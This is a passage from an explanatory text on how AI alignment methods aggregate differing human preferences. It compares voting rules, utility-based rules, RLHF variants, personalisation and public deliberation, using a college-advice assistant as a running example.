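When the company counts only its customers, the rules choose three different options. When it also counts the 25 non-users, every rule except maximin chooses C. In this example, whom the company counts affects the result more than how it combines their preferences. Maximin's choice doesn't change because it ignores how many people are in each group. It would choose the same option if there were 99 low-income students and one better-off student.

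### Harsanyi's argument for adding up utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for a weighted sum of utilities without first assuming that utilities should add up. Suppose each customer judges gambles by their expected utility, and the company does the same using its own measure of how good outcomes are for the customers overall. Suppose also that the company is indifferent between two gambles whenever every customer is.

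1. If two gambles give every customer the same expected utility, the company values them equally. So its value for a gamble can depend only on the list of customers' expected utilities.
2. A 50/50 mixture of two policies gives each customer the average of her expected utilities under the two. Because the company also uses expected utility, its value for the mixture is the average of its values for the two policies. The same holds for any other mixture.
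3. The only functions that always turn mixtures into mixtures in this way are weighted sums plus a constant.

So the company's value must equal w(1) × u(1) + w(2) × u(2) + … plus a constant, with one weight for each customer. If the company also prefers any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, the weights can all be positive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums.

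Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices between gambles determine her utilities only up to a scale and a starting point, so multiplying all of Ana's utilities by ten wouldn't change any of her choices. Giving everyone equal weight therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale. One common proposal sets each person's worst option to 0 and her best to 1. Better-off customers' utilities then become 1 for A, 0.83 for B and 0 for C, while low-income customers' become 0, 0.375 and 1. The averages are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.40, so B wins instead of C, though the theorem is compatible with both results.

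The other rules that use utilities have a similar problem with the point from which utilities are measured. If low-income customers get nothing from A that they wouldn't have without the assistant, the company might set their utility for A to 0, which makes their utilities for B and C 0.3 and 0.8. Nash welfare then chooses C instead of B.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses this to argue for averaging. Comparisons reveal only the differences between options' scores, so adding 0.5 to all of the low-income customers' scores would not change any of their choices. But maximin would then choose A, because the lowest scores would be 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.30 for C. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) ranks the options the same way for every set of scores that fits the data. This rules out maximin and Nash welfare as rules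 for comparison data.

That is a good reason not to run maximin on raw reward scores, but a weaker reason to think that averaging is fair, because it concerns what the data can show. The company could instead collect better data, for example by asking students how they would manage without the assistant. Averaging also assumes that people with equally strong preferences choose equally consistently. If they don't, a customer who has strong preferences but clicks carelessly will appear to have weak ones.

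Rough comparisons between people's utilities seem meaningful, although some philosophers and economists disagree because nobody can observe two people's satisfaction on one scale. Parents, doctors and judges make such comparisons all the time, and it's hard to doubt that a student who can't afford college has more at stake in hearing about grants than one who finds the subject boring. Even if we refuse to compare utilities, the Borda count does so implicitly by treating a step in one person's ranking as equal to a step in anyone else's.

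In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to a different premise, that a group should judge gambles by expected utility. Suppose the company can give one scholarship to Ana or Ben, and thinks both outcomes equally good. If it judges by expected utility, the company must be indifferent between giving the scholarship to Ana outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin is fairer because it gives Ben a chance. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that being passed over without a chance is bad for Ben, so his utility should include that harm. But including it makes utilities harder to measure, and a comparison of two chatbot answers won't capture it.

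### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* states. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out what happens when their beliefs differ.

Critch considers two parties who will share a machine and who differ in both what they want and what they expect to happen. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by its own beliefs. He proves that any such policy evaluates each party's prospects using that party's own beliefs, and updates the weights as the machine observes the world:

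new weight is proportional to old weight × the probability that the party gave to what the machine observed

Suppose two school districts buy an assistant together and start with equal weights. North predicts a 90% chance that most students' questions in the first month will be about money, and South predicts a 30% chance. If most are about money, each district's weight is multiplied by the probability it gave, so North's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and South's becomes 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Scaled to add up to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25. If the districts gave the same probabilities for a second prediction and it also came true, their weights would become 0.90 and 0.10. If most of the first month's questions were about something else, South's weight after that month would be 0.875.

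People who disagree about the facts can both expect to gain from a bet. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Splitting the cake gives each a utility of 20, but giving it all to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green gives each an expected utility of 27, by their own beliefs. Every policy that puts fixed weights on their utilities is worse than this one for at least one of them.

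Whether this is fair depends on how the parties came to disagree. If two well-informed companies negotiate over a shared system, each accepts the risk of losing influence in return for a chance of gaining it, so neither has much reason to complain if it loses. Critch assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob knows something that Alice doesn't, she would do better to bargain for his information.

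But Alice and Bob can't both be right. Whatever the true chance of red is, their expected utilities under the bet add up to 30, so at least one of them can expect no more than 15. If they split the cake, the total is 40. Economists call this spurious unanimity, because both sides favour the same policy for contradictory reasons. A designer could instead calculate everyone's expected utility from the best available evidence and keep the weights fixed. The robot would then split the cake.

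The rule is harder to defend when it is applied to the public. Being good at predicting what a machine will see doesn't make someone's interests more important. Low-income students often know less about how colleges work, so they could lose influence for the same reason they need advice. The 25 non-users never agreed to a bet. Critch doesn't claim that Pareto optimality is enough, and notes that serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal.

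### Training a model to follow a rule

To maximise average utility, a developer can train a separate reward model for each type of person and average the models' scores, but this takes more data, training and storage than a single reward model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes a method that instead trains the policy directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimisation does. With enough data this method would reach the right policy, but it uses only comparisons on which every type agrees. The paper also proves that no direct method that would reach the right policy with enough data can use the comparisons on which types disagree. In the college example the two groups disagree about every pair, so the method would have nothing to learn from.

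For maximin, the best-known method is MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, place it among methods that sort people into clusters by their preferences and learn several reward models at once. The sorting can alternate between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts her choices and retraining each model on the annotators assigned to it. The final step trains the policy to raise the score of whichever group does worst:

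maximise: the lowest group average of r(group, response) − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

If the two reward models matched the customers' true utilities and the penalty was very weak, the policy would give roughly 80% B and 20% C. But comparisons don't determine where each group's scores start, so a company that trained on them without checking could end up with A. The result also depends on the clusters, because a small group that the sorting merges into a larger one gets no protection.

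Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, trains a policy towards a maximal lottery. (It takes its name from Nash's theory of games, and has nothing to do with Nash welfare.) Developers first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer each. Since it doesn't give responses scores, it can represent a cycle. The policy then competes against another policy, often a version of itself, and training makes winning responses more likely. The goal is:

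choose the policy that maximises its lowest average margin against any opponent

The margin is the share of people who prefer the policy's response minus the share who prefer the opponent's. A policy that reaches the goal does not lose on average against any opponent. In practice, training also penalizes both policies for drifting from the starting model.

Halpern and colleagues present this as a way to avoid compressing preferences into a single score. It also handles the four wordings of campus advice from the earlier example, because exact duplicates share the probability that a maximal lottery would have given to one copy, so adding them can't turn a loser into a winner.

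Developers who want to keep a reward model can change its loss. An and colleagues propose one loss for the Kemeny rule and another for the Copeland rule. Let d be the score of the response that the annotator preferred minus the score of the other one. Then:

Kemeny loss = 1 / (1 + exp(d/τ))

When τ is small, the loss is close to 0 if the scores rank the pair as the annotator did and close to 1 if they don't. Summing the loss therefore counts disagreements, as the Kemeny rule does. The sign estimator, which other researchers designed to recover average utility, maximises the number of agreements and so follows the same rule. The Copeland loss also levels off once a response is clearly ahead, and it includes a small penalty on large gaps to stop the scores from growing without limit.

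An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the Copeland loss gives the higher score to the majority's choice. They also prove that a count of wins based on the fitted scores approaches a Copeland count. These results don't settle what happens when the majorities form a cycle. If the curve is very steep and the penalty very small, the total loss again counts disagreements with individual votes, which would make it another version of the Kemeny rule. Their experiments use only synthetic data, so they don't show whether either loss would work in a large language model.

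### How much utility comparisons can lose

Distortion measures what a method loses by learning from comparisons instead of utilities. For a given population, we divide the best achievable average utility by the average utility the method delivers. Majority rule gives the 75 customers an average utility of 0.40 when 0.54 was possible, a ratio of 1.35. A method's distortion is its highest ratio over all possible populations.

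Classical results show that the Borda count has infinite distortion if people always choose the option they prefer. Gölz and colleagues assume instead that people choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies the difference between two utilities by k, the same measure of reliability as before. Gölz and colleagues call k the temperature and write it as β. They suggest that k is about 4.6 if someone choosing between her best and worst options would pick the worst 1% of the time.

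Suppose the 75 customers chose this way. Better-off customers would often pick the option they like less, because they care less about the choice, whereas low-income customers would rarely do so. C would win about 51% of choices against A and against B, so Nash learning would choose C, which has the highest average utility. Standard training would choose B, with a Borda score of 0.54 against 0.51 for C and 0.45 for A. The ratio for standard training would be 0.54 / 0.49 = 1.10, a small loss.

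The worst cases are much worse:

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Standard reward training | At least about k, at most about k²/4 | Exponential in k, or unbounded |

These are approximations for large k. The exact bound for Nash learning is (k/2) × (1 + e^−k) / (1 − e^−k). When k is 4.6, this is about 2.34, so Nash learning always achieves at least 43% of the best possible average. No method can guarantee better if each person makes only one comparison. With more comparisons per person, the same limit applies to any rule that avoids favouring an option that loses to all the others.

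The limit comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. When k is 4.6, a utility gain of 0.01 adds about 0.0115 to the chance that a response is chosen. A gain of 1 is a hundred times larger but adds only 0.49. Small gains therefore have up to 2.34 times as much influence as they should. Suppose about 19% of people get a utility of 1 from one response and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81% get nothing from that response and 0.1 from each of the others. All the responses then win half their comparisons, so the data can't show which one has about 2.3 times the average utility of the others.

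Standard training does worse with a limit on drift because its scores depend on which responses it compares. Suppose most comparisons involve a response c that the starting policy almost never gives. Because of the limit, the policy can only shift between two other responses, a and b, but their scores depend mainly on how often each beats c. Suppose also that 96.5% of people get a utility of 1 from c, 0.22 from a and 0 from b, while the other 3.5% get 1 from b and 0 from a and c. When k is 4.6, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so training favours b, although a's average utility is six times as high. With k at 10 and a much smaller minority, a's average utility can be up to 500 times b's. If the developer can also choose which responses to pair with each other, this ratio has no upper bound.

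A company might face this situation if it mostly compared its assistant's answers with those of a much stronger model. But the proof relies on extreme numbers, and it doesn't show that ordinary chatbots lose nearly this much. Developers often compare answers that their own model wrote, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard training can be when the comparisons come from the starting policy. They also assume unlimited data in the bounds above and study one prompt at a time, so the results don't include errors from applying preferences learned on one prompt to another.

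The bounds are more useful for choosing between methods than for predicting how a model will behave. Nash learning has a guarantee that standard training lacks, which is a reason to try it but not evidence that people would prefer a chatbot trained that way. A method with a poor worst case can still do well on real preferences. Gölz and colleagues add that public leaderboards such as LM Arena's fit the same Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. The top-ranked model could therefore be less useful on average than one below it.

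A rule can also do well on average while serving one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it. If customers' choices are firm, Nash learning gives A every time, and low-income customers get 0.10 when they could have had 0.90. Learning a separate policy for every combination of overlapping groups could mean solving up to 2^K problems for K groups, or 1,024 for ten groups, with little data for each. The paper examines whether one method can satisfy all the groups with much less work.

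### Reasons to misreport

All of these rules assume honest answers, but people can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this is true of every rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings, as long as at least three options can win and no one person is a dictator.

Rules that use utilities are especially easy to manipulate. If better-off customers claim that A is worth 1 to them and B and C are worth nothing, A's average rises to 0.64 and C's falls to 0.36. Low-income customers could answer by claiming that only C is worth anything, but A would still win by 0.60 to 0.40. Once everyone exaggerates as much as possible, ranking options by average utility is the same as counting first choices. Under maximin, people gain by exaggerating how bad the other options are for them. If better-off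 customers say that B is worth 0.05 to them and C nothing, A wins because its lowest utility, 0.10, is higher than that of B or C.

Choosing one person at random and giving everyone that person's favourite response removes the incentive to lie. Among the customers, this random dictatorship gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time, so better-off customers have an expected utility of 0.48 and low-income customers 0.42. The mixture of 80% B and 20% C gives both groups 0.50, so removing the incentive to lie in this way leaves both worse off. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single model can reproduce the expected results of a random dictatorship, so there is no need to pick a person at random.

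Another approach reduces the benefit of lying without eliminating it. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using a median to combine separate estimates from different labellers, so an extreme answer moves the result no further than a moderate one on the same side of the median. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe this method as approximately safe from manipulation.

An earlier version of Wojtowicz and colleagues' paper says that misreporting isn't yet a major issue for chatbots but will probably matter more as AI systems make more consequential decisions. This seems right for paid annotators, who usually have little to gain from how the finished model behaves. It may be less true of companies or political groups whose members can press feedback buttons.

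### Combining effects on people instead of answers

Most rules so far settle one question at a time. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose looking at everything a system does to each person across all its decisions. This allows a group that loses on one question to gain on another, and it can include people who never use the system, as long as someone has estimated what they want.

The proposal assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the system chooses between two responses on each occasion. Then:

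impact = average over occasions of (features of the first response − features of the second) × (chance of giving the first − ½)

A person's gain over a system that flips a coin is the sum of each feature's impact multiplied by the weight she puts on that feature. Any mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable, so the set of achievable impacts is convex. Finding the best policy is therefore a standard optimisation problem, and the designer can add limits on how much anyone loses.

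Suppose half of the college assistant's decisions are whether to give financial-aid information instead of campus advice, and the other half are whether to use a friendly tone instead of a plain one. Better-off customers lose 0.3 from the aid information and gain 0.2 from the friendly tone. Low-income customers gain 0.8 from the aid information and lose 0.1 from the friendly tone. The table shows average gains per decision.

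| Policy | Gives aid information | Uses friendly tone | Better-off | Low-income | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always | Always | −0.025 | 0.175 | 0.055 |
| Highest average with no group losing | 83% of the time | Always | 0 | 0.108 | 0.043 |
| Majority vote on each question | Never | Always | 0.125 | −0.225 | −0.015 |

The limit on harm lowers the average by 0.012, which seems a small loss for a policy that leaves neither group worse off than a coin flip would. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that voting question by question gives nobody a reason to lie and follows everyone's wishes when they all agree. But here it does worse on average than a coin flip, because the same 60% of customers win both votes. If the 25 non-users could vote too, the assistant would always give aid information and never use the friendly tone.

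This approach makes the trade-offs between people easier to see, but the company needs a lot of information, including how often each kind of question comes up and how much weight each person puts on every feature, on a scale comparable across people. Better features can capture some cases where utility isn't a simple sum, such as aid information that is useful only before a deadline. But if nobody includes deadlines as a feature, the calculated impact will be just as high for students who get the information too late.

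### The rules compared

| Rule | Information it needs | Whom it favours | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count (standard reward training) | Anonymous comparisons | People whose favourites most others find acceptable | The winner can change when someone adds or removes other responses |
| Majority rule, Copeland, Kemeny | Comparisons of every pair | The majority on each pair | It ignores how much the minority loses, and majorities can form a cycle |
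| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | The share of people who prefer each response to each other one | The majority, or a mixture when there is a cycle | Its guarantee for the whole population doesn't protect groups |
| Average utility | Utilities on a common scale | People with the most at stake | It rewards exaggeration and can leave a group very badly off |
| Nash welfare | Utilities with a meaningful zero | People with low utility, in proportion to their numbers | Moving the zero can change the winner |
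| Maximin (MaxMin-RLHF) | Groups, and utilities with a common scale and zero | The worst-served group, however small | A tiny group can outweigh everyone else, and a group that nobody identifies gets no protection |
| Random dictatorship | Each person's favourite | Every group, in proportion to its size | Everyone may prefer a compromise that it never chooses |
| Critch's shifting weights | Utilities, starting weights and predictions | Whoever predicts best | People with poor information lose influence |
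| Highest average impact with limits on harm | Everyone's feature weights and the mix of decisions | People with the most at stake, within the limits | It misses effects that the features don't describe |

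## Choosing between one model for everyone and several

Every rule in the last section produces one policy, which treats all students who ask the same question alike. A company can also build a system that gives different people different answers, or that shows each person several, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. In the college example, this could remove most of the conflict, since each customer could get the answer she likes best.

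### How often several answers have majority support

Malaysia's independence can defensibly be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how often Malaysians accept more than one answer to a question. Language models wrote three answers to each of 107 questions on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of the study's 20 participants then marked each answer as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none.

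Of the 107 questions, 85 (79%) had at least two answers that a majority of the three raters found acceptable. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others. Answers in the third position came top on only 14 questions, but had majority support on 73.

The figure of 79% is correct, but chance alone would produce a similar figure. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of questions would have had two or more answers with majority support. So the figure mostly reflects how readily people accepted answers, and it doesn't show that different answers appealed to different kinds of people. The share falls to 21.5% if all three raters have to accept an answer. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of real differences in outlook, though Chua and colleagues present only a few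 of these reasons.

They also did not train a reward model. Standard training only drops an answer with nearly as much support as the most popular answer if the optimisation is strong.

Discarding an acceptable answer doesn't always harm anyone, either. In the study's four examples, all three raters accepted the answer that the rule kept, so they would lose variety but still get something they approve of. Low-income students are much worse off when the college assistant keeps only campus advice (A), because that advice is nearly useless to them.

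### Five ways to give more than one answer

| Approach | How it works | Data it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing several answers | The system writes answers from different viewpoints and displays them together | Evidence of which viewpoints people hold | Which viewpoints deserve a place, and which comes first |
| Letting users steer | The user says what she wants and the system picks the policy that fits best | A description of each policy and a request from the user | What to do for people who don't know what to ask for |
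| Sampling from a mix | The system picks a policy at random, in proportion to its support | The share of people behind each policy | Why a particular user should accept an unlucky draw |
| One model per group | The developer sorts people by traits or past choices and trains a model for each group | Annotators' identities or traits, and many comparisons from each group | Who defines the groups, and what to do about disagreement within them |
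| Personalising | The system estimates each user's own preferences | Some choices from each user, and shared data from many others | Which wishes to refuse, and how to count effects on other people |

Sampling is useful for creative work, where a user who dislikes one story can ask for another. For advice, sampling is often worse than a compromise. In the college example, it amounts to the random dictatorship described earlier. Customers would get the answer they like least 48% of the time, and average utility would be lower than with the mixed advice (B).

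Showing campus advice and financial-aid information (C) together would give every student what she needs, but the answer would take longer to read. A student who believes she could never afford college may also skip the financial-aid information that would help her.

None of these approaches is enough when everyone must share one outcome. Suppose a school board asks the assistant whether to spend its counselling budget on campus visits or on help with aid forms. The assistant could describe both options, but the board has to choose one for every student. If the assistant tailors its recommendation to the board member who asked, it favours one side of a dispute in which the students have no say.

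### A few reward models that match the population's split

Training a model for each group usually requires knowing who made which choice. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this by learning a small set of reward models, called an ensemble, from anonymous comparisons. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The ensemble is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that prefer one response equals the share of annotators who prefer it. Its error is:

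average over pairs of (ensemble's share for a − annotators' share for a)²

For the 75 college customers, two reward models are enough. One ranks the options A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them C, B, A and has a weight of 0.4. Together they reproduce the 60/40 split on every pair. The developer can then train one policy on each reward model and show users both answers, let them choose a policy, or sample one.

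A small ensemble can closely match the share of people who prefer each response, even when millions of people all differ. Suppose the ensemble consists of k people drawn at random, with each person's preferences serving as a reward model. If a share p of the population prefers one response, the share among the k people will vary around p with variance p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). With 25 people, the average squared error is therefore at most 0.01, which means a typical error of at most ten percentage points, whatever the size of the population.

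This proves that a small ensemble exists, but developers can't look up anyone's complete preferences. Halpern and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find a perfectly calibrated ensemble. They therefore build one step by step:

1. Train a reward model on the shares of annotators who chose each response, instead of on the majority's choice.
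2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share. If the first reward model prefers A to B, the ensemble's share for A is 100% and the customers' share is 60%, which leaves an error of −0.4.
3. Train another reward model to fit these errors. The negative error for A pushes it towards preferring B.
4. Add the new model and recalculate all the weights. Here they would become 0.6 and 0.4.
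5. Repeat until the error on held-out data stops falling.

They tested this on four datasets with several judgements per pair of responses, using reward models built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In one of the datasets, other AI models supplied the judgements. Ensembles of two to four reward models had a lower error than the best possible single model that always picks the same response from a given pair. The gains tapered off at about six models.

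That standard is easy to meet, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a split. For the college customers, its predictions of 57% and 63% are only three points off, so its squared error is about 0.001, compared with 0.16 for a model that always sides with A. An ensemble's main advantage is that it contains several consistent rankings. A policy trained on the single model's scores would still mostly give A, even if those scores accurately predicted that 40% disagree.

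An ensemble can also match every pair and still contain the wrong rankings. The same two reward models would fit the scattered group from the earlier example perfectly, although 27% of its members like B best and neither model ranks B first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Their way of handling extreme views could create another problem for small groups, because it doesn't distinguish dangerous views from unusual needs. They prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limit on how much calibration suffers. Suppose 10% of customers ranked the options C, B, A and the rest ranked them A, B, C. The minority's reward model would disagree with a randomly chosen customer 90% of the time, and the majority's only 10% of the time. A filter that removed any model with more than five times the lowest possible disagreement would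 delete the minority's model.

The researchers had each reward model rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts, and found that the rankings differed. This suggests that policies trained with those reward models would differ too, but the researchers didn't take the last step of training them, so nobody in the study used one.

### Learning one user's preferences from a few choices

Training a separate reward model for each user takes far more comparisons than most users would ever make. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's preferences are built from the same few ingredients in different proportions:

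reward for user i = λ(i, 1) × φ(1) + λ(i, 2) × φ(2) + … + λ(i, J) × φ(J)

Each φ scores a response on one feature, such as formality or length, and each λ is the weight that user i gives that feature. Suppose φ(1) measures campus content and φ(2) measures financial-aid content. Campus advice scores 2 and 0, and financial-aid information scores 0 and 2. A student with weights of 0.2 and 0.9 has a reward of 0.4 for campus advice and 1.8 for aid information. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap of 1.4 into an 80% chance that she picks the aid information.

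Developers first learn the ingredients from many users who have judged the same responses. They use a standard technique to find the main patterns in a table of users and choices, then adjust the ingredients and weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, the system has to learn only the weights. It shows her the pair of responses for which its prediction of her choice is most uncertain, updates her weights, and picks the next pair. If her early choices have made her interest in aid clear, it might next show her two answers that differ only in tone. The system then uses her weights to guide the language model's answers without retraining the model.

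In tests on simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random. Personalised answers beat the original model's answers 77% of the time after five choices and 85% after 20. Adding more than about six ingredients made little difference.

The researchers then recruited 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices for the system to learn from, then 15 choices between GPT-4o's normal answer and a version rewritten to suit that person. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%). *FSPO* (2025), which presents another method that learns from a few examples, reports a similar result with 50 people, who preferred its personalised answers to the base model's 68% of the time.

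These are good results for so little information, but they mostly concern style. Shenfeld and colleagues learned their ingredients from language models simulating users, and the clearest ones were contrasts such as formal against informal and concise against elaborate. The volunteers also didn't compare answers tailored to themselves with those tailored to somebody else, so some of the 67% could come from rewriting that most people would have liked.

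### How well personalisation works so far

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes the evidence that personalising helps as mixed, because in some comparisons methods that ignore the user do as well as methods that personalise, or better.

Part of the explanation is that personalising can help only when people disagree. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the majority's choice matched each user's own. For five people who judged summaries of Reddit posts, it matched between 81% and 87% of the time, which leaves little to gain. In a dataset of simulated users, the range was 33% to 93%, so at least one user disagreed with the majority most of the time. For the college customers, the match would be 100% for the better-off and 0% for the low-income students. Personalising also helps less when people are inconsistent, because no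 method can predict a choice that someone would reverse next week.

They then compared eight ways of personalising reward models. When users strongly disagreed, the methods' performance differed by up to 36%. The best method, which combines each user's data with everyone else's, performed up to 6% better than training a separate model for each person. But personalising also lowered scores on tests of safety and reasoning by up to 20%. The study used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and only five to eight users per dataset, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current systems. The results still suggest that learning a person's tastes can weaken other things the model has learned.

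It is also hard to check whether personalisation has worked. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no reward model scored above 76% in any subject area at picking the response that suited the user, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models weren't reliably better. On questions about society and culture, one model with 7 billion parameters scored 75% and a version with 20 billion scored 67%. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.3 between reward models' scores for personalised answers and people's ratings. Trained annotators agreed only moderately about which answers suited a user, so the user is probably the best judge.

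### The case for personalising, and the objections

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. The problem grows when people differ in several ways. If people split 60/40 on each of three independent questions of style, only about 22% (0.6³) are in the majority on all three.

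She also argues that personalisation helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else's answers worse. This is true of the college customers if the alternative is giving everyone A. Personalisation also respects people's right to decide for themselves what a good answer is, and they don't have to explain their needs every time.

One objection to personalisation is that it reinforces what people already think, and Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that it may narrow the information people see. This could harm people who have adapted to having little the most. Suppose again that ten of the 30 low-income customers have given up on college and always choose campus advice. A system that learns from their choices gives them A, so their utility is 0.10, and they never see the information that might change their minds. If everyone got C, their utility would be 0.90. Average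 utility is still higher with personalisation (0.61 against 0.54), so a company that tracks only the average would not notice the harm to these customers.

The assistant could occasionally show people something they haven't asked for. That would help some of the ten but annoy customers who really do find financial aid boring, and someone would have to decide how often to do it.

Personalisation can also serve harmful wishes. A landlord may want an advertisement that discourages families with children, and his choices will favour the wording that does this best. A reward model trained on those choices reflects the families' interests only to the extent that he cares about them. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles, locked-in values and psychological manipulation are real dangers, and proposes personalising only within safety limits that are the same for everyone. This seems right, but people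 still have to agree on the limits. The drop in safety scores in the comparison of eight methods suggests that developers should test whether the limits hold after personalisation.

The objection that better engineering is least likely to answer is that a personalised system gives nothing to people who never use it. The 25 students who get their advice second-hand have no accounts for the assistant to learn from. It would learn from their counsellors instead, and if the counsellors like short answers, it might cut the paragraph on grants. The same is true of a tenant whose landlord uses an assistant, or a hen on a farm that an assistant helps to run. (Agents that infer a user's wealth show that even the user may get a worse choice because of what the system has guessed about her.)

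Personalisation suits questions of tone, length and difficulty, because the user bears nearly all the consequences. Safety limits and decisions that affect other people still need a single answer that applies to everyone.

### Finding agreement by deliberation

Voting counts people's preferences as they are, while deliberation lets people hear reasons, change their minds and suggest options nobody had listed. The customers might, for instance, agree on campus advice that opens with two sentences on how to find out what a family would pay.

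The best-known attempt to bring public input into a language model is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals through Polis, an online platform, but did not discuss them. This produced the list of 75 principles later used to test the models trained on citizens' panels.

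Polis groups people who vote alike and can then score each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it. Suppose 60% of customers are better-off and the rest are low-income. One rule is supported by 95% of better-off customers and 20% of low-income ones, and another by 55% and 75%. The first rule has slightly more support overall, 65% to 63%, but the second has the higher Polis score, 0.41 to 0.19. This method rewards support from both groups, but it leaves out rules on which they disagree, where developers most need guidance.

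Anthropic trained one small model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The public model showed less social bias on a standard test across nine categories, such as age and disability, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a request positively than to refuse it. Anthropic's staff chose the population to consult, merged similar statements, turned them into principles that the training method could use, and decided what to do with the result. The company later added a principle from the exercise, about disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3 and kept control of the rest of that document.

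The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind described in 2024, is closer to a real deliberation. It is a language model that mediates small-group discussions in the United Kingdom on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. Each group member writes an opinion. The system drafts several group statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses a voting rule to pick one. Members then criticise the statement and the system revises it.

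More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. This is promising evidence that AI can help people find wording they agree on, but a group can agree and still be unfair to people outside it. The statements were also about public policy, not rules for an AI system, and they did not change any model's behaviour.

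In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a public-input exercise on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to rank possible responses to value-laden prompts and explain their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with what the document implied and looked for changes to the document that would bring the two closer. It adopted some of these changes and declined or postponed others. Their effect on the models depends on how closely later training follows the document.

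Anthropic reported that it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude to comment on the constitution it released in January 2026. Experts can spot mistakes that the public would miss, but they are not a representative sample of the people Claude affects.

In each of the company exercises, the developer chose the questions and kept the final say. That may be defensible, since the developer is legally responsible for its product and a public vote could approve something dangerous. But it means the participants didn't decide how the system behaves. A company could give them more power by committing in advance to adopt any rule that passes a set threshold, or to publish its reasons for rejecting one. It would also have to invite people like the 25 non-users.

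### Agreeing on standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people with a stake in a system deliberate and agree on standards for the role it plays, instead of pooling what everyone prefers. We already judge people by the standards of their roles. A good school counsellor tells a student about aid she may qualify for, admits what he doesn't know and doesn't take money from the colleges he recommends, whether or not most students would have voted for these rules.

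People can accept such standards without wanting the same things. A better-off student who finds grants boring might still agree that a college adviser should mention them, because her own family could lose its income. Such standards are also another reason to have several AI systems, because the standards can vary by role instead of by user. A university's recruitment assistant could promote the university's campus if applicants know whom it works for, but an independent adviser could not.

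Setting standards for each assistant's role deals better with harmful wishes than personalisation does, because the role can include duties to other people, such as a landlord's assistant's duties to tenants. It can also protect people who never use the system, if they or their representatives help set the standards.

But it is much less precise than an aggregation rule. "Tell students about aid they may qualify for" rules out A but allows both B and C. The parties also don't negotiate as equals, since the company can release its assistant without any agreement and the students can't stop it. One could instead ask which standards everyone could reasonably accept, whatever their bargaining power. Someone would then have to judge what is reasonable on behalf of people who aren't there, which raises the same difficulties as choosing a proxy.

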